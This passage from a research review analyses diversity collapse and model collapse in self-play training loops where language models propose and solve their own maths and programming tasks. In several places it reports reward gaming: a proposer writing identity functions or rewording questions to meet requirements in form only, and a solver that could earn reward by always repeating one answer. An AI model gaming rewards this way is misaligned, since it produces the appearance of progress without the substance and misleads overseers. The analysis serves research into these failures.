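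This drift is puzzling because the reward should prevent it. The proposer earns nothing for a question on which more than 70% of the solver's answers agree. Dineen and colleagues give several examples in which the proposer stated a wrong answer to an easy question. In one, Sophie buys 126 seeds, plants 34 one day and 58 the next, and the solver must find how many are left. The proposer's answer was 92, but all ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 34. The researchers write that such questions earn the maximum reward, but under the formula in their paper, unanimous agreement earns zero.

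If the software did reward these questions, that would explain the drift, because writing an easy question with a wrong stated answer would be a simple way to earn reward. It would also explain why the share of correct stated answers roughly halved as the questions became easier. If the formula is accurate, the initial drift remains unexplained, but the plateau has a plausible cause. GRPO compares four questions at a time and provides no learning signal when all four receive the same reward. If the four are independent, all of them would fall outside the band about 61% of the time when 11.8% of questions are in it, and about 77% of the time when 6.4% are. Only the repetition penalty would make the rewards in those groups differ.

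The settings differed in other ways too. Dineen and colleagues rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer, while the standard loop rewards it for matching its own majority answer. Their proposer batches were much smaller, with 64 questions compared with 2,048 in *Questioning the Questions*. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, pushes the questions towards olympiad problems or primary-school exercises. The two accounts do show that questions can become repetitive in either case.

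### Broken questions that look hard

Adding conditions to a question doesn't always make it harder. Li and colleagues illustrate *R-Zero*'s growing complexity with a number-theory question from each round, but several of these questions are flawed.

The first-round question is to find the smallest n whose square has exactly twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice a whole number is even. The second-round question is to find a perfect cube that has no prime factor below 10 and whose digits multiply to a perfect square. The number 1 trivially meets these conditions.

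By the fifth round the proposer had invented a property that no number has. A number n is "super-divisible" if, for every divisor d of n, dividing φ(n) by d leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) is the number of integers from 1 to n that share no factor with n other than 1. But 1 divides every n, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. The fourth-round question is better. The task is to find the smallest prime p for which k is both a perfect square and one more than a multiple of 4, where k is the smallest positive exponent such that 2^k leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. The question overlooks p = 2, for which no such k exists, but it is otherwise sound, and the answer is 73.

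A third-round question from another of their series asks how many ways there are to split the integers from 1 to 2023 into three sets, where the first has twice the sum of the second and the third has three times the sum of the second. The total of the integers, 2,047,276, would have to be a multiple of six. It is not, so the answer is zero. The question is valid, but one line of arithmetic is enough to answer it.

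*Questioning the Questions* measured how common such faults are, again with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge, using 200 questions per round taken before the agreement filter. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The researchers then continued the run to round ten, when the share was 49.0%. That 9.5-point rise is just within the range that chance could produce with samples of this size, so validity may have levelled off or improved slightly after round five, but it did not keep falling at the early rate.

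The questions that reached the solver were worse. For a separate dataset, the researchers removed duplicates from the solver's training sets for the first five rounds and drew 460 questions from each. They excluded questions whose answers they could not verify, which left 2,240, of which 923 (41%) were valid. Of the 1,317 invalid questions, 29% contained a contradiction, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. Nearly all of the rest were badly formed.

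More than half of the faults were therefore contradictions or impossible requirements, as in two of Li and colleagues' examples. A proposer that adds conditions to make a problem harder will sometimes add one that conflicts with the others. This could explain why validity fell as complexity rose, although *Questioning the Questions* did not test whether questions with more conditions were more often invalid.

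Many questions of the most common types were also invalid. In round five, three types accounted for 59.5% of the filtered questions used for training, and only about 28% of all the filtered questions were valid. On these estimates, more than half of the questions in the three types would be invalid even if every valid question belonged to one of them.

The researchers asked *R-Zero*'s solver from each of ten rounds to answer the same 297 questions and reject any that were invalid. It rejected only 10% to 26% of the invalid ones. In ordinary training the solver isn't asked to reject questions, so most invalid ones probably receive a pseudo-label too.

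By round ten, pseudo-labels were failing on valid questions too. GPT-5.6-Sol produced reference answers for the valid questions in that round's sample, and the solver's majority answer matched only 2.06% of them. The researchers' modified loop had started at a similar rate but still matched 54.69% in round ten. The remaining valid questions may have become very hard for this solver, the solver may have deteriorated, or both. Deterioration is probably at least part of the reason, because the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks had fallen to 34.6 by then, compared with 46.2 for the untrained model.

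Far more questions counted as valid in Dineen and colleagues' run, and a more lenient judge may not be the only reason. A question about trays of cookies is much easier to state correctly than one about an invented property of divisors, so their run may also have produced fewer broken questions than the other.

### Tasks that grew more varied

By contrast, in *Absolute Zero*, the loop in which a Python interpreter checks the answers, Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's programs became more complex and more varied during training on four measures. Two were standard software metrics for complexity. The other two measured variety by how many edits would turn the syntax tree of a new program into those of reference programs, and by how rare each answer was among all the answers so far. None of the four was part of the reward.

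Two features that *R-Zero* lacks could produce this result. The prompt includes some of the proposer's earlier tasks and a request for something different, and the interpreter keeps the proposer from earning reward for most kinds of broken task.

However, the edit distances are hard to separate from complexity. Longer programs have larger syntax trees, and turning one large tree into another usually takes more edits. Unless the measure corrects for size, the distance would rise as the programs grew longer, even if they all solved the same kind of problem. Longer calculations may also explain the rarer answers.

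Zhao and colleagues noticed a simpler kind of degenerate task when they tried to make the proposer build new programs from old ones. It was meant to produce harder tasks by applying a new function f to the result of an earlier function g. The model often wrote an f that returned its input unchanged, so that f(g(x)) was just g(x) and the task was no harder than before. The model met the requirement in form only, much as *R-Zero*'s proposer satisfied a penalty on shared wording. Despite the rising curves for *Absolute Zero*, Dineen and colleagues cite an analysis of it by Chae, Alam and Rastogi, *Towards Understanding Self-Play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), among the works that they take to show proposers settling on narrow templates.

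*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that training a proposer can increase variety. The loop starts from one prompt that names a topic, and the same model writes and answers the questions. With four sampled answers, the proposer receives a reward of 1 unless all four agree or all four differ. It receives no extra reward when close to half the answers agree and no penalty for repetition.

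In the arithmetic version, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an earlier and smaller Qwen model, to write calculations with numbers of up to three digits. They compared tasks written one at a time during training with a set of 6,400 that the model wrote in advance, 16 per call over 400 calls. For the advance set, they asked for problems ranging from easy to hard. They plotted both sets using principal component analysis, which reduces high-dimensional data to a few axes. The tasks from training were spread much more widely on the plot, and the model that trained on the advance set learned less.

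Their sample arithmetic tasks suggest that the extra variety came from using more operations and combining them in more ways. The proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189 at the start, 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7 at step 10, and 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 at step 20. In the programming version, the proposer's tasks went from squaring each number in a list to finding the longest run of consecutive elements without a repeat. These are single examples, but they fit the wider spread on the plot.

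The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the proposer, because the model also wrote the two sets of problems in different ways. Problems written in one call share a context, and a model that has just written several sums may continue the pattern. The experiment lacks a comparison set written one problem at a time by a proposer that is never updated.

Chen and colleagues ran a version without updating the proposer, but reported only its accuracy. It scored 93.4% on three-digit multiplication, compared with 94.8% when they updated the proposer every five steps, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The two roles share weights, so the proposer may still have changed as the solver learned. Even so, the small difference suggests that how the model wrote the tasks mattered more than the proposer's reward, at least for multiplication.

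### How both results could hold

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from comparisons with different baselines. *Questioning the Questions* compared a proposer's later questions with those from its first round. Chen and colleagues compared the tasks from an updated proposer with a fixed set. A proposer's tasks could lose half their variety during training and still be more varied than those from a model that writes 16 at a time.

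Chen and colleagues' comparison also pools tasks from a period in which the proposer was changing. If the proposer wrote simple sums early on and long expressions later, the combined set would look broad even if the tasks at each step were all alike. *Absolute Zero*'s answer measure compares new tasks with all earlier ones, so it too can rise simply because the tasks change over time.

The length of training may also explain some of the difference, because a proposer that explores at first could still settle on a few types of task later. Chen and colleagues trained for 100 steps of 64 tasks, which also comes to 6,400 tasks, and their examples stop at step 20. *R-Zero* generates 8,000 candidate questions per round, and the concentration in *Questioning the Questions* built up over five rounds.

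The breadth of the starting topic probably matters as well. A model asked for a three-digit arithmetic problem starts with very simple tasks that have little room to narrow further, and almost any attempt to make them harder will add new operations. A model asked for a competition problem from any field of mathematics starts with a wide range, and the easiest way to earn the reward may be to keep only the kinds of problem that already work. If this is right, the same training could increase variety when the topic is narrow and reduce it when the topic is broad. Nobody has tested this by running the same training loop on topics of different breadth.

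### Changes that happen together

The round-by-round measurements of narrowing come almost entirely from one framework, one subject and one family of small models. *Questioning the Questions* also reports a training run with OctoThinker-3B, which is based on Meta's Llama models, but it analyses the questions only from the Qwen run. Chen and colleagues used Llama models for programming and reported only benchmark scores. It is not known whether much larger models narrow at the same rate, or whether models that propose open-ended writing tasks narrow at all.

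Even within *R-Zero*, observation alone can't separate narrowing from the other changes. Over the five rounds in which the top-five share rose from 17% to 69%, about half of the valid questions disappeared, and the solver's benchmark score peaked in round three and then began to fall. Several changes also coincided in Dineen and colleagues' run, where by round two the questions were easier, more of the stated answers were wrong and the Vendi score had stalled. A solver might do worse because it sees the same exercise too often, because most of those exercises are broken, or because its pseudo-labels are wrong. A weakening solver could also cause the narrowing, since repeating one type of question yields more reward when the solver becomes erratic on that type.

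## What theory predicts, and the link to model collapse

Changes that happen together in a training run may still act at different speeds, which simple models can estimate. Even if every task were valid, a proposer's tasks could lose variety in two ways. The proposer loses rare types by chance when it learns from a limited sample of its own tasks, and it learns to write more of the types that earn more reward. Chance loss is also the basic mechanism of model collapse, which researchers have mostly studied in ordinary text and image models.

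### How retraining loses rare content

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on the output of the previous generation. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare content is. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

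Three sources of error add up over the generations. A finite sample can miss rare content. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also distort the result, even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

Shumailov and colleagues isolated sampling error by analysing a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. A kind of item with probability q is absent from a sample of M items with probability (1 − q)^M, which is about 37% when q is 1/M. Once a kind is missing from one generation's sample, no later generation can produce it. In the long run only one kind survives, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its share of the original data.

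They also ran an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. Each generation of the model was given blocks of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, and the following generation trained on the results. Over time, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. After a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

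The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so chance alone may not explain the drift towards probable text. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, doubled. Discouraging repetition therefore did not protect these models, although the penalty applied to phrases within a text, whereas *R-Zero* penalises similar questions in a batch.

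### Keeping the original data

In Shumailov and colleagues' mathematical models, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Error on real data grew when earlier data were replaced but stayed bounded when data accumulated. The result held for language models of several sizes and for models that generate molecules and images.

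The proof uses a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to the previous one's predictions with fresh noise added. If new data replaces the old, every fit adds about the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If new data is added to the old, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error due to noise never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit.

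*Collapse or Thrive*, by Kazdan and colleagues, confirms that models can remain stable under accumulation even as the share of real data in the pool shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for maximum-likelihood estimation, the standard way of fitting a model to data, but only under regularity assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, where collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the pool keeps all the data.

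These results don't transfer directly to a loop that starts without human-written tasks, because such a loop has no original data to keep. *Absolute Zero* accumulates its past tasks, which can preserve variety the proposer has already produced, but its pool started from a single trivial function. *R-Zero* is closer to replacement, since its solver trains on a new set of questions each round.

### One term, several meanings

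Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 earlier publications and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, merged or missing modes (clusters of similar data), lost tails, or new content absent from the original data. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

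Two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

A single result can involve several kinds of collapse with separate causes. When researchers repeatedly fit a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, its variance shrinks to zero and its distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders at random, not because the variance shrinks.

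They conclude that training on web data is unlikely to make future models useless, but that models will lose some rare content, at an unknown rate. They call it unrealistic to assume that, in large-scale pretraining, each generation discards all earlier data or that each model starts from its predecessor's weights. Self-training loops often do both, so the conclusion about pretraining is weak evidence about these loops. They acknowledge that other settings may differ.

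Later work has added more definitions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens with near certainty in a single chain of models, on the grounds that developers usually train only one chain and can't average over many. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

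*S-BGM* (2026), a preprint without peer review, extends the term to loops with a proposer and a solver, where it means that the solver's performance levels off or falls after a few rounds. In a five-round run of *R-Zero*, the preprint also found that the questions became concentrated in fewer clusters and the solver's agreement scores in fewer ranges. Yet it classes the later plateau of its own modified loop as natural saturation, arguing that the model had absorbed most of what its own questions could teach and that the base model's limits constrained further gains. Using one term for both narrower tasks and a weaker solver makes it hard to ask whether one causes the other.

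Researchers also disagree about how much real data prevents collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. The finding that a vanishing share can suffice does not necessarily contradict either paper, because it concerns whether error stays bounded as data accumulates, and bounded error can still include some permanent loss.

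### Narrowing by chance

The worked models of chance, reward and outside tasks below are this reference's own illustrations. They give a sense of scale and were not fitted to training data.

Suppose that a proposer writes n tasks and that its successor reproduces exactly the mix of types among them. Let F be the chance that two tasks drawn at random share a type. The effective number of types is then 1/F, so 100 equally common types give an F of 0.01 and an effective number of 100. (This differs slightly from the entropy-based count in the Vendi score when types are unequal.)

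Every task from the new proposer copies the type of one of the n old tasks. Two new tasks copy the same old task with probability 1/n, and then they certainly match. Otherwise they copy two different old tasks, which match with probability F. On average, therefore,

new F = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × F,

which rearranges to

1 − new F = (1 − 1/n) × (1 − F).

Population geneticists use the same equation for random drift. If a task set starts with 100 equally common types, about 95 effective types remain after five rounds when n is 10,000, and about 29 when n is 200. Chance can therefore narrow a small task set quickly, but it hardly affects a large one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) studies the same process for words and notes that earlier guarantees of total collapse apply only after a number of rounds comparable to n. It also bounds the number of distinct words that remain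 before that point.

Accumulation helps in this model for the same reason as in the regressions. If the pool keeps every task, adding the k-th batch of n tasks shrinks 1 − F by a factor of only 1 − 1/(nk²). With n = 200, the effective number of types levels off at about 55 instead of falling to one.

*Questioning the Questions* found much greater concentration than sampling loss alone would produce at the batch sizes it used. By the fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of the sample, which puts F at 0.118 or more and the effective number of types at 8.5 or less. If the run began with 65 equally common types, which would fit its first-round figures, chance alone would produce this narrowing in four updates only if n were about 37. With n at 2,048, the number of questions in a single batch of the proposer's training, the same narrowing would take about 225 rounds. With n at 8,000, the number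 of candidate questions in a standard round, it would take about 880.

This conclusion assumes that types are fixed and separate, that tasks are drawn independently and that no new types appear. It also assumes that the proposer copies its own tasks, whereas *R-Zero*'s proposer learns from rewards. A question affects that proposer's update only if its reward differs from others in its group, so the number of questions that affect the update can be much smaller than the batch. In Dineen and colleagues' run with the four-billion-parameter model, batches had 64 questions, and about 12% of final-round questions fell in the useful range. That left about eight per batch, few enough for chance to affect which types the proposer learns to favour. The same percentage of a 2,048-question batch would be about 240.

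A real proposer also doesn't start with all task types equally common. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 queries each without examples. DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied set, with a Vendi score of 12.0, and GPT-5.5's set scored 11.1. The researchers attribute the collapse of task diversity to models sampling their own high-probability outputs without outside correction. Their comparison involved no training rounds, so it shows that a set can be narrow before training begins, but not how it narrows further.

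### Narrowing by reward

Reward can act much faster. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If one group of task types earns more than the rest, and training continues until it reaches the best solution, then

new odds of the group = reference odds × exp(reward advantage / β).

The odds are the group's share of tasks divided by the share of all other tasks, and the reward advantage is the group's average reward minus the average reward of the other tasks.

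In *Questioning the Questions*, the share of the five largest types rises from 17% to 69% between rounds one and five, which raises its odds from 0.205 to 2.23. That is a factor of about 10.9, or about 1.8 for each of the four updates. A reward advantage of only about 0.6 times β is enough to produce this rise. If β is 0.17, for example, tasks of these types need to earn only an extra 0.1.

The factor needed may be larger than 1.8, because the five types that led in round five may not have led in round one. If all 65 types were equally common at the start, any five would have made up 7.7% of the tasks, and reaching 69% would take a factor of about 2.3 per round. The agreement filter may also account for part of the rise, but *R-Zero*'s proposer doesn't train on the filtered set, so a filter that always favours the same type to the same degree would raise that type's share in every round without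 compounding.

In practice, the length of training probably matters more than the penalty. *R-Zero*'s proposer takes five steps per round, and *S-BGM*, which builds on *R-Zero*, uses the same number with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. If β were 0.01 and each round reached its best solution, a reward advantage of 0.1 would multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so one round would be enough for almost total concentration. The slower rise in the observed run suggests that training stopped well short of the best solution. However, GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its coefficient is not exactly the β in the formula.

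The loop should slow on its own, because the uncertainty reward for a type should fall as the solver's answers to it become more consistent. The repetition penalty is meant to act sooner. Suppose a common type earns an extra 0.1 and the penalty deducts each type's share of the batch. Ignoring the small deductions for rare types, the common type stops growing once it makes up 10% of the batch. But if BLEU splits it into 22 equal clusters, the deduction is at most 1/22, or about 0.045, so the type keeps an advantage even when it fills the whole batch.

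Biased selection of samples can also speed up ordinary model collapse, according to work summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). *SynthSentry* (2026) lists curation among the factors that determine what survives retraining.

### Fixed and moving reference models

How far selection can go depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. If the reference is always the original base model, training can multiply that model's odds by exp(reward advantage / β) only once, no matter how many rounds it runs. If the reference is the previous round's model, each round multiplies the odds again, so after t rounds they are the same as a fixed reference would allow with β divided by t.

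The table applies a factor of 1.8 per update to a group of types that starts at 17%. It assumes that the reward advantage stays constant and that every round reaches its best solution.

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 17% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Previous round's model | 17% | 27% | 40% | 55% | 69% | 96% |

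A fixed reference limits concentration only if β is large enough. With the factor of 22,000 above, the group would exceed 99% even with a fixed reference. A penalty strong enough to keep the task distribution close to the base model's also retains much of that distribution's narrowness, including the base model's tendency to repeat a few kinds of question.

The training objective in *S-BGM* measures divergence from the old policy, the version of the model that produced the current samples, so the reference moves with the model. Nobody appears to have compared how moving and fixed references affect task diversity while keeping the rest of a self-training loop the same.

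The closest evidence concerns the variety of a model's answers rather than its tasks. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for six rounds on its own solutions to human-written mathematics problems. In each round, the model learned to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones, with the previous round's model as the reference. The variety of its solutions fell steadily, which fits the compounding in the table. But they did not test a fixed reference, so something other than updating the reference could have caused the decline.

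Qin and colleagues also pooled solutions from all earlier rounds. In one setting, on grade-school problems, this raised the share of distinct word sequences among correct solutions from 0.309 to 0.348. In another, on competition problems, it lowered the share slightly, from 0.647 to 0.636. Choosing varied solutions from the pool helped more reliably. Accumulating data keeps old content available, which slows its loss by chance, but training can still favour only some of it.

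### A share of tasks from outside

Now suppose that a share a of each round's tasks comes from outside the loop, always from the original 100 equally common types, and that the proposer learns the combined mix. Two tasks both come from the loop with probability (1 − a)², in which case they match with probability F. Any pair with at least one outside task matches with probability 0.01. The equation for chance loss becomes

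new F = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × [(1 − a)² × F + (1 − (1 − a)²) × 0.01].

With a = 0.1 and n = 200, F settles at 0.0355, which corresponds to about 28 effective types, instead of rising to 1. With a = 0.01, the number of effective types settles at about five.

People can disagree about whether a small outside share prevents collapse because they define collapse differently. In the 1% case, the loop never falls to a single type, but it has collapsed if losing 95 of its 100 effective types is enough to count. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses a similar mixture for image-generating models, in which a fixed proportion of each round's data is fresh. It finds that truncation, a numerical approximation in these models, is enough by itself to make them drift progressively further from the real data. This means that errors other than chance loss need their own analysis.

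Taking 10% of each round's tasks from outside protects a small loop from chance loss, but it is much less effective against selection, where reward steadily favours one group of tasks. Suppose the favoured group makes up 17% of the outside tasks and reward multiplies its odds by 1.8 in every round. With 10% of tasks coming from outside, the group's share settles at about 82%. Holding it at 40% would require about 39% of tasks to come from outside.

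This assumes that the outside tasks affect what the proposer writes. If they are only added to the solver's training set, the solver is guaranteed some variety, but the proposer's own tasks can keep narrowing. The model also assumes that outside tasks are finished examples, while many anchoring methods use a document or an example to prompt a new task. The proposer could turn many different documents into the same kind of question, which would make the effective outside share smaller than it looks.

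### Does a loop run out of things to learn?

Liu and colleagues explain stalled training in terms of how much the solver can still learn from its tasks. They argue that processing the information already in the three roles' shared weights can't add information in the classical sense, but can make some of it usable by a learner with limited computing power.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The proposer chooses an input and computes the output, and the solver must work backwards from the output. The solver can learn from such tasks unless the gap between proposing and solving is so wide that they look like noise. But if the solver improves and the proposer doesn't keep up, the new tasks contain little that the solver hasn't learned, and progress stops. They conclude that the proposer and the judge must improve with the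 solver, that the model's capacity must grow, and that the loop must search for new material. They doubt that a fixed collection of documents is enough, because the loop can exhaust that too.

They used epiplexity to estimate the learnable information in programming tasks like those of *Absolute Zero*. In one experiment, models of different sizes learned from tasks written by three proposers. Tasks from Qwen3 4B contained the most learnable information, followed by those from Qwen2.5 14B and then Qwen2.5 7B, so a larger proposer was not always better. Of the task types, induction, in which the solver reconstructs a program from examples, contained the most. The estimate rose and then fell as the learning model grew, and the researchers attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data.

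Their other experiment ran *Absolute Zero*'s algorithm on Qwen2.5 3B for nine rounds and measured each round's tasks.

| Task type | Solver reward, round 1 | Solver reward, round 9 | Epiplexity, round 1 (thousand bits) | Epiplexity, round 9 (thousand bits) | Epiplexity, range over nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.296 | −0.150 | 75.7 | 474.3 | 75.7–474.3 |
| Abduction | 0.147 | 0.941 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 48.8–183.3 |
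| Deduction | −0.036 | 0.318 | 146.2 | 160.0 | 45.2–160.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that rewards mostly rose while epiplexity fluctuated, which they take as a sign that the loop was not steadily increasing learnable information. They also say that the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks collapsed into a few patterns, but they report no accuracy figures for the solver's decline. The measurements do not show learnable information running out, since all three types ended with at least as much as they started with.

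The estimates for induction, abduction and deduction all jump between two levels. For induction, five rounds fall between 75.7 and 77.2, and the other four fall between 458.9 and 474.3. A problem with the estimate seems more likely than a sixfold change in the tasks that repeatedly reverses itself. The procedure reports the value from whichever training pass gives the shortest total description of the data. If two passes are nearly tied, a small change in the tasks could switch the procedure from one to the other. This is a conjecture, but until someone rules it out, the swings are weak evidence about the loop.

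The abduction results fit the theory particularly poorly. By round eight, the solver's reward was 0.908 and the proposer's had fallen from −0.152 to −0.459, which suggests that the tasks had become easy. Yet epiplexity was highest in that round. This may be because epiplexity also counts structure in the text of the tasks, whether or not the solver has mastered the skill. Liu and colleagues caution that not all learnable information is useful for completing tasks and that researchers have not yet validated epiplexity widely.

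This explanation comes close to restating the problem. If "learnable" data means whatever would improve the solver, then a solver that has stopped improving has by definition run out of it. The claim becomes causal only with a measure of learnability that doesn't depend on the solver's later progress. Such a measure should fall before performance does, and raising it while holding the number, validity and difficulty of tasks constant should restart progress. The nine-round experiment doesn't test either prediction.

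Loops can also stall for other reasons. Yu and colleagues report that with EasyRL, a self-training method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a seven-billion-parameter model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds improved the scores little or lowered them. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in the pseudo-labels had accumulated. Wrong labels can follow a pattern that is easy to learn, so a solver could keep learning patterns from its data while getting worse at mathematics.

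In a closed loop, a model creates new tasks only by reworking what its weights already contain. This is a reason to expect harder versions of one type of problem to lose their value, and it links the loss of variety to stalled progress through a mechanism that researchers could test.

### The two collapses compared

Diversity collapse and model collapse arise through different processes but can look alike, because in both, rare types disappear and a few common ones remain. A proposer that stops writing most kinds of task meets Schaeffer and colleagues' definitions of model collapse based on lost tails or vanishing variance.

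| | Model collapse in its basic form | Diversity collapse in a loop like *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop copies | The previous model's output, which the next model learns to imitate | The proposer's weights, adjusted to make high-reward tasks more likely |
| What selects | Chance, with help from sampling methods such as beam search that favour probable output | The proposer's reward, and then the filter on the solver's training set |
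| Outside check | The original data, if the developers keep them | None in *R-Zero*; in *Absolute Zero*, an interpreter that checks whether tasks run but not whether they vary |
| What stops it | Larger samples, a pool that keeps the original data, or fresh data in each round | A reward advantage that disappears as a type becomes common or the solver masters it, or a strong penalty towards a fixed model |

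*R-Zero*'s solver is closer to classic model collapse than its proposer is. Because the solver learns from pseudo-labels, each round reinforces the answers the previous solver already tended to give. Minority answers become less likely even when they are correct, and keeping every old question in the pool would not bring them back if the old labels were wrong too. The same loop can therefore narrow the questions through reward and the answers through self-labelling.

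## Experiments that change the tasks and hold the rest fixed

Several things go wrong at once in a long *R-Zero* run, so researchers can find out which one causes the damage only by changing one and holding the others fixed. Three research groups tried this in 2026. Dineen and colleagues made the questions more varied, Pu and colleagues changed the rule that admits tasks to training, and an experiment in *Questioning the Questions* replaced broken questions with repaired ones.

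At least three faults could hold a solver back. Diversity collapse leaves it practising too few skills. Label error trains it towards wrong answers, either because most of its sampled answers to a valid question were wrong or because the question has no right answer. In reward exploitation, the solver earns reward without solving the task, for instance by always giving the same answer when the judge rewards agreement. All three can occur in one run, but more varied questions would directly fix only diversity collapse.

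### A random mask on the proposer's vocabulary

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Vocabulary dropout removes part of the vocabulary before the conversion. For each token, Dineen and colleagues draw a random number m that is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, and set

masked score = the original score if m = 1, or −∞ if m = 0.

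A score of −∞ gives the token a probability of zero. The tokens that mark the question and its boxed answer are exempt, because the loop couldn't parse the output without them. The researchers tried α = 0.85 and α = 0.75, which block about 15% and 25% of the vocabulary. The mask applies to the proposer both while it trains and while it writes the solver's questions, but never to the solver.

Training can still reinforce a template under a repetition penalty if the template's reward outweighs the penalty. Masking a token prevents the proposer from using it, whatever the reward. With a permanent mask, the proposer could learn one substitute phrase and use it every time, so Dineen and colleagues draw a new mask for every batch.

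If the opening "Find the smallest positive integer n such that" takes eight tokens, all eight survive a 25% mask in about 10% of batches and a 15% mask in about 27%. In the other batches, the proposer has to word the opening differently, but it could write "Determine the least whole number k for which" and then pose the same divisibility exercise. The mask forces variety in wording. The study measures variety from the text of the questions, so its results don't show whether the required skills also become more varied.

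Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to vary the text, but at temperatures of 1.5 and above the proposer could not fill a batch with valid question-and-answer pairs, and the loop broke down in the first round. A high temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including those that make a sentence incoherent. The mask leaves the relative odds of the remaining tokens unchanged, which may be why the proposer still works with it.

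### More variety, but not always a better solver

Dineen and colleagues ran each version for five rounds with three random seeds and tested the final solver on six mathematics benchmarks. They did not pick the best checkpoint afterwards, which removes one common source of inflated results. They also tested the 25% mask in each phase alone. The table shows the variety of the questions from all five rounds, measured by Vendi score, and the solver's average score.

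| Where the 25% mask applies | 4B Vendi score | 4B solver | 8B Vendi score | 8B solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary loop) | 52.1 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Proposer's training only | 55.7 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 41.8 |
| Question writing only | 64.3 | 37.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Both | 70.2 | 36.5 | 57.2 | 43.8 |

With the eight-billion-parameter model, the solver improves as variety rises in every row, and the full mask adds 4.4 points. With the four-billion-parameter model, variety rises even more, but every masked version scores below the ordinary loop. The lighter 15% mask scored 39.3 with the smaller model, better than the full mask, and 41.1 with the larger one. The extra 18 effective types should have helped the smaller solver if narrow questions were its main limitation.

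Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to express the same thing, so it can work around a heavy mask without losing coherence. That may be right, but the accuracy of the proposer's stated answers gives it little support. By the fifth round, the full mask had lowered the share of correct answers by similar amounts for both models, from 37.7% to 31.9% for the smaller and from 38.0% to 32.4% for the larger, although only the larger model's solver improved.

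The average gain of 4.4 points is also less certain than it looks. About five-sixths of it comes from AMC and two years of AIME, competition sets with only 100 questions in total. On the other three benchmarks, which have 2,729 questions, the average gain is 1.5 points. If errors on the six benchmarks are independent, the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 1.7 points in the overall difference. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the possibility isn't negligible, because three runs per version give only a rough estimate of the error.

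All four masked versions of the larger model beat the ordinary loop, and that consistency is more persuasive than the size of the best result. But all four were compared with the same weak baseline, so an unlucky set of ordinary runs would make every one of them look good. After five rounds, the ordinary loop had raised the model's average only from 38.9 to 39.4, and the model's AMC score had dropped from 45.8 to 40.8, with a standard error of 7.7.

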